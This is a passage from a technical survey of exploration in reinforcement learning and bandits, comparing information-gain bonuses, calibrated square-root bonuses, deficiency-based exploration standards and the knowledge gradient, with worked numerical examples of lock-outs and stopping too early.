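The theorem then covers an agent that uses the gain as its bonus anyway. The agent knows the rewards, always takes the action with the highest score, and has an exchange rate that doesn't grow with the number of episodes, K. For any such rate, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state problem. With probability at least 1/24, the agent takes the best action in that problem at most N* times, however long it runs.

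In this problem, a risky action leads with equal probability to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. A safe action always gives a reward slightly below 1/2. The gap depends on the exchange rate and the prior. With a rate of 1 per nat and the weakest prior the theorem allows, N* is 800 and the safe action gives a reward of 0.497.

Suppose the risky action leads to the good state at most 390 times in its first 800 tries, an average of 0.4875 or less. The information bonuses and the remaining effect of the optimistic prior add at most 0.00625, so the risky action's score is at most 0.494. The safe action's score is always at least 0.497, so the agent never takes the risky action more than 800 times. The 1/24 figure comes from an inequality that holds for every N*. For 800 tries, the actual chance of such a run is about one in four.

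Expected regret is then at least (K − 800)/7,680, which grows linearly with K. The loss is small, about 0.003 per episode, but further experience never reduces it. A rate ten times as high raises N* to 53,792, but the agent then fails with the same minimum probability on another problem, where the two actions differ by only 0.0004.

The fixed exchange rate is therefore an essential assumption. An agent that knows K in advance could choose a higher rate for longer runs. But unless its prior is extremely optimistic, it would have to raise the rate at least in proportion to √K to keep its regret proportional to √K.

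The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action. The standard active inference agent in Kandemir and Çelikok's analysis instead chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. At a fixed precision, every action keeps some minimum probability. The agent therefore never abandons the best action, but its regret still grows in proportion to K because it also keeps taking worse ones.

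Two of the neural-network methods described earlier, VIME and the disagreement between several networks, measure information or variance, which both shrink as 1/n. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that their theorem applies to simple versions of these methods that keep a separate count for each state and action. They find the same mismatch in Gaussian processes, a standard model of unknown smooth functions. In these models, the information from an observation is at most proportional to the square of the agent's uncertainty, while the usual confidence width is proportional to the uncertainty itself.

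Kolter and Ng had already proved in 2009 that an agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n isn't guaranteed to come close to the best behaviour in every world. They also proved that a bonus proportional to 1/n brings an agent close to the Bayes-optimal one. The two results are compatible because a Bayes-optimal agent may itself accept some risk of a lock-out. An agent that cares mainly about the near future loses little by giving up an action that is better by 0.003. This doesn't justify refusing test Y, because the agent that refuses it gives up far more expected reward than it would lose by running the test.

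### The square-root correction

Since the information gain falls as 1/n, its square root falls as 1/√n, the same rate as the error. Pinsker's inequality, which limited the value of a test in the previous section, makes the connection precise. Kandemir and Çelikok use it to prove that the variance of the agent's belief about an action's future value is at most

½ × R² × information gain,

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible future values. In the example of successes and failures, R is 1 and the gain is about 1/(2n), so the limit is 1/(4n). This equals the actual variance when the two results are equally likely.

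Their corrected agent, calibrated active inference, always takes the action with the highest score and uses the bonus

2R × √(ℓ × information gain) + a smaller term that falls as 1/n,

where ℓ is a logarithmic factor that determines how cautious the agent is. This is equivalent to an exchange rate that rises as √n while the agent keeps trying the action. Lu and Van Roy had used a similar square root in 2019 to bound regret averaged over a prior. Kandemir and Çelikok's guarantee instead holds with high probability in each world that their model covers.

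Powers of the information gain other than the square root would not work as well. With a cube root and a fixed weight, the bonus would shrink so slowly that the agent would keep returning to a worse action, and on some problems regret would grow at least as fast as K^(2/3). Even with a square root, the agent can stop trying an action too early if the weight never grows. In one example, the risky action leads to the bad state 64 times in a row, which has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. The risky action's score falls to 0.191, below the safe action's 0.25, and the agent never tries it again. Letting the weight grow with ℓ makes such runs negligible.

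For an agent with A actions that takes T steps in episodes of length H, the regret of calibrated active inference is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(Γ × X × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter only early on. Γ is the largest number of states that any action can lead to. The proof resembles the one for information-directed sampling, but here the limit on the total information grows with the logarithm of K.

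The bound is larger than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of √Γ, as mentioned in the previous section. If an action can lead to 100 states, this factor makes the bound ten times as large. Kandemir and Çelikok acknowledge that, for a fixed reward function, calibrated information gain gives no better guarantee than counting visits. The bonus is also very conservative. After 10,000 visits in the four-state problem, ℓ is above 50, and the bonus is dozens of times the typical error.

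Because R depends on the rewards, a bonus of this kind can also be larger when the stakes are high. Suppose the agent in the three-hypothesis example used the previous section's cap on the value of a test, the largest possible loss times √(gain / 2), as its bonus. After a negative X, the bonus for Y would be about 2.5, so the agent would readily give up 0.06 to run the test. But an agent with such a bonus tests too much. If C had a probability of only 0.001 and the stake were still 6, the bonus would be 0.38, even though the test would be worth just 0.006.

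### Raising the exchange rate as information runs out

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, keep the information gain as it is and ask how high the exchange rate must be. Their condition, which they call sufficient curiosity, is that in every round

λ ≥ the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions.

This guarantees that at least one action provides information worth its cost. The agent in the three-hypothesis example meets the condition at first, because X costs 0.06 per bit and the agent accepts costs of up to 0.1 per bit. After a negative result from X, the only remaining useful test costs 0.119 per bit, so the condition fails and the agent stops.

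If the condition always holds, the action that the agent chooses costs no more than λ times the information it provides. Li and colleagues add up these costs over all the rounds. Since the information can't exceed the prior entropy, H₀, the total expected cost is at most λ_max × H₀, where λ_max is the highest rate the agent has used. From this they derive that the expected probability of all false hypotheses together falls to ε within

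λ_max × H₀ / (D × ε)

rounds. D measures how well the agent's actions separate the true hypothesis from the others. The prior must have finite entropy, which it may not have if there are infinitely many hypotheses.

This guarantee assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions that can expose false hypotheses. D refers to the actions the agent takes, and it is positive only if, in every round, the false hypotheses predict a higher average cost for the chosen action than the true hypothesis does. If the agent repeats an action that has the same expected cost under every hypothesis, D is zero and the formula gives no limit. The proof also bounds only the average over all rounds, so the probability of the false hypotheses is low in at least one round, but not necessarily in the last.

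A second theorem uses the same condition to bound regret when the agent searches for the best point of an unknown smooth function. The bound includes λ_max times the largest amount of information the agent could collect, so a higher exchange rate weakens the guarantee. It also includes the sum of the errors in the agent's estimate of its own regret. If these errors don't shrink over time, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

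In experiments by Li and colleagues, rates that were too low or too high both caused problems. With a small set of hypotheses, they tried rates of 2, 0.8 and 0.05, and the agent needed a high enough rate to learn which hypothesis was true. In a search over a one-dimensional function with rates from 0.3 to 6, regret was lowest at the lowest rate that still provided enough exploration. Simulated sensors that had to track a chemical plume without becoming saturated needed a higher rate when their measurements revealed less about the plume, but too high a rate made the estimates worse. The two simplest experiments averaged only five runs per setting.

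Their practical advice is harder to follow than it appears from the theorems. They recommend raising the rate when the expected information gain is small, but elsewhere they recommend starting high and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. A falling rate satisfies their condition only if the expected cost shrinks faster than the information gain. If the cost falls as 1/√n and the gain as 1/n, the rate must rise.

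*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes adjusting the exchange rate automatically. One part of its schedule estimates the current ratio of regret to information and raises the rate when useful information is scarce. Another part lowers the rate as the agent approaches the certainty it needs. Neither part fully solves the first problem, because the agent still has to decide how much certainty it needs about an improbable hypothesis, and that depends on the stakes. An agent can also explore with a probability tied to the information gain instead of adding a bonus, which requires no exchange rate.

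### The case for a bonus that disappears

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) treats the shrinking bonus as an advantage. An agent that adds a bonus to its rewards solves a slightly different problem from the one its designers set. If the bonus never disappears, as can happen when it rewards prediction error in a noisy world, the agent may never settle on the best policy for the original rewards.

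They prove that an information bonus doesn't have this fault under certain conditions. In their model, the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. They assume that the agent's belief converges to the true function as data accumulate. The information gain from another observation then approaches zero, so the value of any policy with the bonus approaches its value under the original rewards.

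Caron and colleagues also estimate how quickly this happens. If the agent models the function with a suitable Gaussian process, the bonus disappears at a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. With d and α both equal to 2, the rate is n^(−1/3). This is slower than 1/n, but it doesn't contradict Kandemir and Çelikok's lemma. The models differ, and Caron and colleagues derive their rate from how fast the belief converges, which shows only that the bonus shrinks at least that fast.

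The two analyses reach opposite conclusions about the shrinking bonus because they make different assumptions about the data. Caron and colleagues assume that the belief converges to the truth, and their rate applies to data that arrive passively or at random. They don't prove that an agent following the bonus will collect such data. Kandemir and Çelikok let the agent's own choices determine what it sees. Their locked-out agent can run for a million episodes and still have only 800 observations of the risky action. Its belief about that action never converges, so Caron and colleagues' assumption doesn't hold. The bonus stays above zero, at the value it had after the last try, but that is too low to make the agent try the action again.

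So the theorems don't conflict, and an agent can have the advantage that Caron and colleagues describe without the lock-out. The square-root bonus also approaches zero if the agent keeps trying every action, but more slowly. Caron and colleagues mention older methods that guarantee enough exploration with a bonus of 1/√n based on visit counts. The papers do differ on the exchange rate. Caron and colleagues allow it to decrease over time, which would make the bonus shrink even faster than the information gain.

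Their experiments don't settle whether lock-outs matter in practice. To show that the bonus disappears, they measured it while a simulated car that had to climb out of a valley took random actions. The information gain fell towards zero, but prediction error and the entropy of the forecast levelled off well above zero. Random actions can't produce a lock-out, because they don't depend on what the agent has learned.

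In another experiment, the agent did use the bonus to choose its actions, planning 100 steps ahead with a learned model. It got the car out of the valley within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was the same everywhere, and in 18 of 20 when it varied. With a bonus for the entropy of the forecast, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. The information bonus also helped in mazes that gave a reward only at the goal. But in tasks like these, the agent has almost no other reward to pursue until it has reached the goal, so even a very small bonus can direct the search. The lock-out theorem concerns a different situation, in which the agent already has a good option and the better one looks slightly worse after an unlucky start.

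## Unlimited hypotheses and choices that cannot be undone

In the lock-outs of the previous section, the agent gave up on an action because another seemed to give more reward. An agent that values only information never has that reason to give up on an action. If it has finitely many hypotheses and counts all the information it will ever collect, it never chooses one way of acting when another would give it strictly more information. But with infinitely many hypotheses, it may skip a decisive test, and if it can't undo its choices, running one test may prevent it from ever running another.

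### Comparing what two policies could learn

These claims require a definition of "learning more" that doesn't depend on the score being examined. Viteri and colleagues use the standard from the first section, under which one policy explores at least as well as another if a randomised procedure can turn the first policy's records into convincing imitations of the second's.

They call this procedure a decoder. Under each hypothesis, the policy to be imitated produces every possible record of n steps with some probability, and so does the decoder when it works from the other policy's records. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The decoder doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so its error is the largest distance under any of them. The deficiency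 is the error of the best possible decoder:

δ(E, T) = min over decoders G of [ max over hypotheses h of TV(G(E), T) under h ],

where E is the evidence the agent collected and T is the record it would like to reproduce. One policy explores at least as well as another if, for every n, this error approaches zero as the first policy collects more data.

Suppose an agent can run only one of the two tests in the three-hypothesis example. X, which reveals whether A is true, gives the same negative result under B and C, so a decoder given only that result must guess whether Y, the test for C, would have been positive. Guessing with a fair coin is wrong half the time under each hypothesis, and any other way of guessing is wrong more than half the time under one of them, so the deficiency from X to Y is 1/2. The deficiency from Y to X is also 1/2, because Y can't separate A from B. By this standard,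 neither test can replace the other for exploration, although X provides more than three times as many bits.

The idea comes from statistics. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, traces it to a 1949 paper by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, followed by David Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953. Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if it allows decisions that are at least as good whatever the loss function. Many pairs of experiments, such as X and Y, can't be ranked this way, and Lucien Le Cam introduced the deficiency to measure how far one experiment falls short of another. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains that when the deficiency is zero, the first experiment is more informative than the second in Blackwell's sense.

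The deficiency also limits how much expected payoff an agent can lose by basing its decision on the imitation instead of the real record. Whatever the agent's prior, the loss is at most δ if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and at most 6δ if they range from 0 to 6.

Viteri and colleagues always compare policies from the original starting point, so an opportunity the agent has already lost still counts against its policy. But they let the agent collect data for as long as it needs. A policy explores completely if it explores at least as well as every other policy. It doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis, which may be impossible whatever actions the agent takes.

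### A guarantee for finitely many hypotheses

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information is consistent with this standard if there are finitely many hypotheses, actions and observations, and the prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability. Whenever one policy explores strictly better than another, its expected total information is strictly higher. An agent that maximises total information therefore never picks a policy if another available policy explores strictly better. If some available policy explores completely, the agent will pick one that does.

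For the proof, suppose that policy P explores at least as well as policy Q. A decoder can then turn P's records into Q's with almost no error. Processing a record can't add information about the hidden parameter, so P's total information, I(P), is at least as high as Q's.

The rest of the proof shows that the totals can be equal only if Q also explores as well as P. A second decoder works backwards. Given one of Q's records, it draws a record of P's from among those that could have produced it, with the probabilities implied by the prior. By Pinsker's inequality, the best achievable average error in imitating P is at most

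√( (I(P) − I(Q)) / 2 ),

with information in nats. If the totals are equal, this average error can be made as small as one likes.

The average error weights each hypothesis by its prior probability. If the least likely hypothesis has probability p_min, the error under any single hypothesis is at most the average error divided by p_min. In the three-hypothesis example, p_min is 0.05, so an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.02 under A, B or C. So if the average error approaches zero, the worst-case error does too, and Q explores as well as P.

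The same theorem holds for any other measure of certainty that is a continuous and strictly convex function of the belief. One example is the sum of the squared probabilities, which underlies the Brier score for forecasts.

However, the theorem applies only to agents that maximise total information exactly. Suppose C had a probability of only 0.001 and B had 0.449. X alone would then provide about 99 per cent of the available information, so an agent that planned slightly imperfectly might never run Y. This is the problem of improbable hypotheses from the previous section, but here it arises even when the agent doesn't have to trade information against reward.

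### The alarm that may never ring

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many hypotheses. In the alarm example from the first section, an agent chooses once, at the start, between inspecting a machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The agent will hear the alarm if it rings, whichever option it chose.

Viteri and colleagues give a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the alarm never rings, 1/4 to the hypothesis that it rings at the first tick, 1/8 to the hypothesis that it rings at the second, and so on. This belief has an entropy of exactly two bits. An agent that inspects learns one bit immediately and, on average, another bit from hearing when the alarm rings. An agent that plays learns nothing at the start, but every silent tick makes it more confident that the alarm will never ring.

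| Ticks so far | Expected information after inspecting (bits) | Expected information after playing (bits) | Probability of a later ring, after playing and hearing only silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.811 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.969 | 1.868 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1.993 | 0.001 |

Both columns of information approach the maximum of two bits, so every policy has the same total, and an agent that maximises total information has no reason to inspect. But as the first section explained, no length of silence can replace the inspection result, so the worst-case error of an agent that plays stays at 1/2. If the agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error is (1 − s)/2.

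The average error, by contrast, shrinks toward zero. Suppose the agent guesses after ten silent ticks that the alarm will never ring. Under its prior, the chance that the alarm stays silent for ten ticks and then rings is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, and this chance halves with every further tick. Each hypothesis about when the alarm rings is tested when its tick arrives, but at every finite time, infinitely many hypotheses about later ticks remain untested. Average uncertainty still vanishes because the total probability of these untested hypotheses keeps falling toward zero.

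The proof for finitely many hypotheses fails here because it divides the average error by the smallest prior probability, and with unlimited hypotheses there is no smallest one. For example, the hypothesis that the alarm rings at tick 11 has a prior probability of 1/4,096, so the agent can be entirely wrong about it and still have a tiny average error.

Whether the remaining error matters depends on how far one trusts the prior. Viteri and colleagues also define a version of their standard that uses the average error, under which an agent that plays explores as well as one that inspects. More generally, they prove that if one policy explores at least as well as another on average and its total information is finite, the two have equal total information exactly when each can imitate the other on average. So an agent with the right prior and plenty of time loses little by playing. The worst-case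 standard protects an agent whose prior may give too little probability to late alarms. Time also matters, because an agent that has to act after one silent tick still has a one in three chance of hearing the alarm later.

Having infinitely many hypotheses doesn't always cause this problem. Viteri and colleagues prove that average and worst-case comparisons agree if every hypothesis has positive probability and the set of hypotheses is compact. A set is compact if every sequence of hypotheses in it has a subsequence whose predictions converge to those of a hypothesis in the set. If the prior also has finite entropy, total information again favours every strict improvement in exploration.

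The set of alarm hypotheses is not compact. As the ringing time moves further into the future, the predictions approach those of a faulty machine, where inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does. No hypothesis in the set describes such a machine. If the agent gave a faulty machine positive probability, playing would leave the agent permanently unable to distinguish it from a working machine whose alarm will never ring, so inspecting would provide more total information.

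### Why discounting favours inspection

An agent with an endless record would know whether the alarm ever rang. Total information is a limit over all time, so it includes this answer in full. But an agent that plays and hears only silence does not have the answer at any finite time.

Discounting removes the tie, because an agent that inspects has more information at every finite time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the expected total is 1.68 bits for inspecting and 1.27 for playing, and with a factor of 0.99 the totals are 1.96 and 1.91. The difference approaches zero as the factor approaches 1, but the agent strictly prefers inspection for every factor below 1. An agent that maximises the information it will have after a fixed number of steps also prefers inspection.

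Discounting can cause the opposite mistake, even with few hypotheses. Suppose there are two unknown fair bits and the agent must choose permanently between learning one of them immediately and learning both after ten steps. The second option explores strictly better, since the standard allows any amount of time. But with a discount factor of 0.9, its two bits are worth 0.70, against 1 for the immediate bit, so the agent chooses the immediate bit. It would wait only if its discount factor were above about 0.93. The theorem for finitely many hypotheses doesn't cover this agent, because it requires undiscounted totals.

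An agent that seeks information gain isn't drawn to the display, because it already knows the random rule the display follows. Some other exploration bonuses make the agent play because of the display. Viteri and colleagues prove that a bonus for surprising observations does this at every discount factor, and that a bonus for rarely seen observations does it if the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period of at least 64 steps. When rewards are discounted, a bonus for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe, also has this effect. The buttons affect the display only in play mode, so an agent rewarded for influence chooses to play.

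### Four bits at once or three in stages

An agent can also be rewarded for learning based on how far each observation moves its belief. The robots in Lee and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, received such a bonus, based on the absolute changes in their probabilities. This kind of bonus can lead an agent to choose a less informative option because its information arrives in more steps.

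Viteri and colleagues show this with sixteen equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible string of four bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or it can learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. It can't switch between these options after the first step.

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
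| Sum of squared changes | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in square roots (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |

Learning all four bits at once raises the probability of the true string from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the probability of each of the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, so the absolute changes add up to 1.88. Learning a single bit doubles the probability of half the remaining strings and reduces the probability of the rest to zero. These absolute changes add up to 1, however many strings remain. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns more than learning all four at once. For both the absolute and the Hellinger reward, the agent prefers the three bits at every discount factor from 0.9 to 1. It can then only guess the fourth bit, so its worst-case error is 1/2.

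The fall in entropy avoids this because each fall starts where the last one ended, as with the repeated tests described earlier, so the agent can't increase the total by taking a longer route. Squared changes in the probabilities have the same property on average, because their expected sum equals the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of a piece of news in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it is never negative, is zero for news that leaves the belief unchanged, and has an expected total over several pieces of news that doesn't depend on their order. KL divergence is valid, and the corresponding measure of uncertainty is entropy. No true distance between beliefs is valid, which rules out the sum of absolute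 changes.

Frankel and Kamenica apply the result to a seller who is paid for each piece of information and can hold some of it back. If the payment is the straight-line distance between the buyer's old and new beliefs, the seller can earn more by splitting one informative signal into two deliveries. They prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward delay. These measures make the seller indifferent to when the information arrives. Any scheme that strictly rewarded prompt delivery in one case would reward delay in another.

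The same indifference produces the tie in the alarm example, where undiscounted information gain adds up to two bits whether the agent gets its answer at once or only approaches it over an unlimited time. The absolute and Hellinger rewards make the agent inspect the machine even without discounting, because inspecting moves its belief further in total. The alarm example alone would therefore be a misleading basis for choosing between the two kinds of reward.

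### When one test rules out another

Even a perfect measure of information can't ensure that every hypothesis gets tested if the agent has to give up one test to run another. In Viteri and colleagues' simplest example, the agent's first action reads one of two unknown bits, and every later observation is zero, whatever the agent does.

If the agent reads the first bit with probability s, its worst-case error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. Reducing one error increases the other, so no policy explores completely, and none explores strictly better than any other. Choosing between the bits with a fair coin gives an error of 1/4 for each, which minimizes the larger error.

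There are four hypotheses here, so the theorem for finitely many hypotheses applies if each has a positive prior probability. But the theorem only rules out choosing a policy when a strictly better explorer is available, and no policy here is a strictly better explorer than another. If both bits are fair, every policy provides exactly one bit of information. If one bit is harder to predict, an agent that maximises information reads that bit, even if far more reward depends on the other.

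In a noisy version of the problem, the agent may choose an unbalanced policy even when a balanced one would provide just as much information. The agent again has to choose permanently between two bits, but it can take five readings, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. In Viteri and colleagues' calculations, the policy they obtained by maximising information always read the same bit. When it imitated a policy that read each bit about half the time, its worst-case error was at least 0.236. Another policy, which chose between the bits with probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, could imitate the half-and-half policy almost perfectly and provided as much information as the first, to within rounding error.

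Lost opportunities also limit what the knowledge-seeking agent described earlier can learn. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, but Viteri and colleagues point out that this applies only to what the agent could still do from its current situation. In the four-bit example, an agent that has chosen the three bits can predict everything that could happen from then on, because no remaining action would reveal the fourth bit, but it still can't tell what the other choice would have shown.

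Viteri and colleagues propose a score that measures these errors directly. It uses an infinite list of target records that together approximate everything any policy could observe in a finite time. If ℓⱼ is the error that remains for target j after unlimited data collection, and the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1, the score is

J = 1 − (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …).

This score is higher for every strict improvement in exploration, however many hypotheses there are, and in the alarm example only policies that always inspect maximise it. In the two-bit example the conflict remains, and somebody has to choose the weights that determine which bit matters more.

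The score is also impossible to compute in general. Suppose an agent can either wait or reveal a hidden bit. One policy runs a computer program while it waits, and reveals the bit only if the program halts. If the program halts, this policy scores the same as one that reveals the bit immediately, because the score doesn't depend on when the agent learns the bit. If the program never halts, the agent learns nothing. An algorithm that could compute the score of every such policy to any accuracy could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Total information is also impossible to compute in general.

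### A planning study on 22 sets of hypotheses

Viteri and colleagues computed policies for 22 small problems, each with four or eight hypotheses, to see what the different scores select when time is short. They generated fifteen of the problems at random, and the other seven were variations on noisy sensors, delayed observations and irreversible choices. The agent had two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. It knew exactly what each hypothesis predicted, so the study tested the scores themselves, not an agent's ability to learn from data.

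With three steps, there are 128 possible plans for choosing actions in response to observations. The researchers looked for policies that could imitate all 128 plans with either the lowest average error or the lowest worst-case error. They compared these policies with ones that maximised information, the Brier measure or a bonus for rarely seen observations, and with random actions. They evaluated the policies on the hardest of the 32,768 possible four-step plans, which they hadn't used to select the policies.

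The policy with the lowest average error did better than the Brier policy on 18 problems, tied on two and did worse on two. The policy with the smallest maximum error did better than the Brier policy on 19, tied on one and did worse on two. This is expected because the researchers selected both policies for how well they imitated other plans, then tested the same ability one step further.

How they combined the errors also mattered, because minimising an average can leave a large error on one plan. Among the policies that did at least as well on the Brier measure as the policy with the lowest average error, they searched for the one whose largest error was smallest. On the four-step test, this policy did better than the average-error policy on 15 problems, tied on one and did worse on six. In 21 of these 22 pairs, neither policy could fully imitate the other, so they are different compromises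 and neither explores better overall.

A further comparison gave the agent four or five steps instead of three. The researchers used each of the six methods to select new policies for these longer periods. They then counted the problems on which a method's new policy could imitate all six policies that the methods had selected for three steps, with an error of at most 0.02.

| Method | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
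|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Rarely seen observations | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Lowest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

At four steps, the Brier policies did best. At five, the policies selected for imitation were clearly ahead, but under a stricter limit of 0.01, the Brier policies tied with those with the lowest average error, at nine problems each. More time didn't always help. On one problem with delayed observations, the four-step Brier policy could imitate the three-step one only with an error of 0.072, although its Brier score was higher. Reducing that error to 0.02 would have lowered its Brier score by about half a per cent.

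Viteri and colleagues don't claim that their approach is better in practice. They designed the comparisons after looking at the 22 problems, so the results aren't an independent test. In an earlier benchmark with ten problems, they judged each policy by how well its records answered yes-or-no questions about the true hypothesis. A score based on sixteen target records tied with Brier on five problems and lost on the other five, and it failed the test they had set in advance.

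The calculations would also be hard to extend to larger problems. Even with only two actions and two observations, adding a fifth step raises the number of possible plans from 32,768 to about 2.1 billion. Viteri and colleagues leave open how to find a score that is practical to compute, and how to check whether an agent's set of hypotheses correctly links what it observes to what it would have observed if it had acted differently.

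## When expected reward gain stops the search early

An agent that scores tests by expected reward gain picks the better test in the three-hypothesis example, but it can also stop exploring while hypotheses that matter remain untested. If it looks only one step ahead, it may find that no single result would change its decision. If it plans all the way ahead, it may still conclude that further tests would lose more reward than they are likely to gain. It may also never try an action because its prior makes that action look too dangerous.

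### One weak result may not change the decision

Suppose test Y, which checks whether C is true, is now very noisy. It comes back positive with probability 0.7 if C is true and 0.3 otherwise. The agent should choose c, which pays 6 under C, only if C's probability is above 0.138. A positive result raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.109, which gives c an expected payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.85 for a. A negative result lowers the probability. The agent picks a whatever the result, so the test's expected reward gain is exactly zero, although it provides 0.023 bits of information.

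Two tests can change the decision. The probability that both are positive is 0.11, and that result raises the probability of C to 0.223. The expected payoff is then 1.34 for c and 0.74 for a, so the two tests together have an expected reward gain of 0.065.

| Number of noisy Y tests | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
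| 4 | 0.086 | 0.119 |

If each test reduces the agent's reward even slightly, a one-step agent with only this test available decides without testing. An agent that plans two steps ahead runs the first test and repeats it only after a positive result, which has a probability of 0.32. It uses 1.32 tests on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each test reduces reward by less than 0.049. After a positive first result, the one-step agent would also value a second test, which would then score 0.203, but it never runs the first.

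The test's accuracy matters in a similar way. If Y gives the right answer with probability r, where r is at least one half, its one-step score is 1.21r − 0.91, or zero if that is negative. The score is therefore zero when r is below about 0.75, even though the information gain is positive for any r above one half.

Economists call this a non-concavity in the value of information. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly broad conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin. In many settings, by contrast, the first unit of a good is worth the most and each further unit adds less. Peter Frazier and Warren Powell studied the same effect for repeated measurements in 2010. One remedy they considered is to score a batch of measurements of one option by its value per measurement. In the example, a batch of two noisy tests would score 0.033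 per test instead of zero.

### Lock-outs with the knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient applies the one-step score to bandits. For an agent that earns a reward on every pull, the usual version gives each arm a score of

estimated average payoff + N × KG(i),

where KG(i) is the expected rise in the highest estimate after one more pull of arm i, and N is the discounted number of rounds that follow. With a discount factor of 0.99, N is 99. The agent acts as though the next pull were its last chance to learn.

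*On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) shows that KG(i) is zero if no possible result of trying arm i would change which arm has the highest estimate. Multiplying KG(i) by N to account for a long future then still gives zero.

In the two-armed bandit from the first section, this can lead to a lock-out. Arm 1 always pays one half, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability of either three-quarters or one-quarter. After one zero from arm 2, the agent estimates its average payoff at 0.375. If the next pull returned 1, the estimate would rise only to one half, the same as arm 1's payoff. KG is therefore zero for arm 2, and the agent pulls arm 1 forever, whatever its discount factor. A Bayes-optimal player with a discount factor of 0.99 would pull arm 2 again (see the section on expected reward gain).

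A KG of zero can also make the agent explore the wrong arm. Edwards and colleagues call an arm dominated if it has a lower estimated payoff than another arm and the agent already has more data about it, which makes it worse for both earning and learning. An optimal agent with an endless discounted future never pulls such an arm. But suppose the agent's beliefs are equivalent to one success in three tries for arm 1 and one in four for arm 2. A failure would lower arm 1's estimate from 0.333 to 0.25, which only equals arm 2's, so no result from arm 1 would put arm 2 ahead, and KG for arm 1 is zero. A success would raise arm 2's estimate from 0.25 to 0.4, which is 0.067 above arm 1's, so KG for arm 2 is 0.25 × 0.067 = 0.017. With a discount factor of 0.9, N is 9 and the scores (estimate + N × KG) are 0.33 for arm 1 and 0.40 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2 even though it is dominated.

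If arm 2 then succeeds, the agent switches to arm 1. Arm 2's estimate is now 0.4, and a failure would lower it only to 0.333, so its KG is zero. Arm 1 now scores 0.63. In a bandit of this kind, an optimal agent would never leave an arm right after a success.

In simulations with a discount factor of 0.98, Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient did worse the more the agent's prior favoured low success rates. When the prior favoured low enough rates, it collected less reward than a greedy agent that ignored learning. Much of the loss came from pulling dominated arms, since a version that never pulled them did much better. Low success rates are common in practice, as when a company chooses among advertisements that few people respond to.

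Yahyaa and Manderick (2012) reached a more favourable conclusion about the knowledge gradient in *The Exploration vs Exploitation Trade-Off in Bandit Problems*. They compared it with several other rules on bandits with 2 to 50 arms and normally distributed rewards. They report that it always performed at least as well as the most competitive alternatives, and clearly better when there were many arms or the rewards were very noisy. However, a different rule came first in one of the four cases they plotted.

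The two studies are compatible because normally distributed rewards have no upper or lower limit. Some result, however unlikely, could always change which arm looks best, so KG is never exactly zero. Edwards and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't pull dominated arms with normal rewards. They also found that the rule works well when each observation is precise, since one pull then provides much of what there is to learn, and that it works worst at moderate noise levels.

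KG can be positive but too small to make the agent explore, even when exploring would increase its expected total reward. Suppose one arm is known to give an average reward of 10. The agent's belief about a second arm's average reward has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gives that arm about a 16 per cent chance of being better. Individual rewards from the second arm also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10. A single pull would then change the agent's estimate by only about 0.1, and KG is less than 10⁻²⁵. Even with a million rounds left, the agent never tries the second arm. If it pulled that arm 1,000 times and then chose the arm that looked better, it would on average lose 1,000 units of reward during the trial and gain about 72,000 afterwards.

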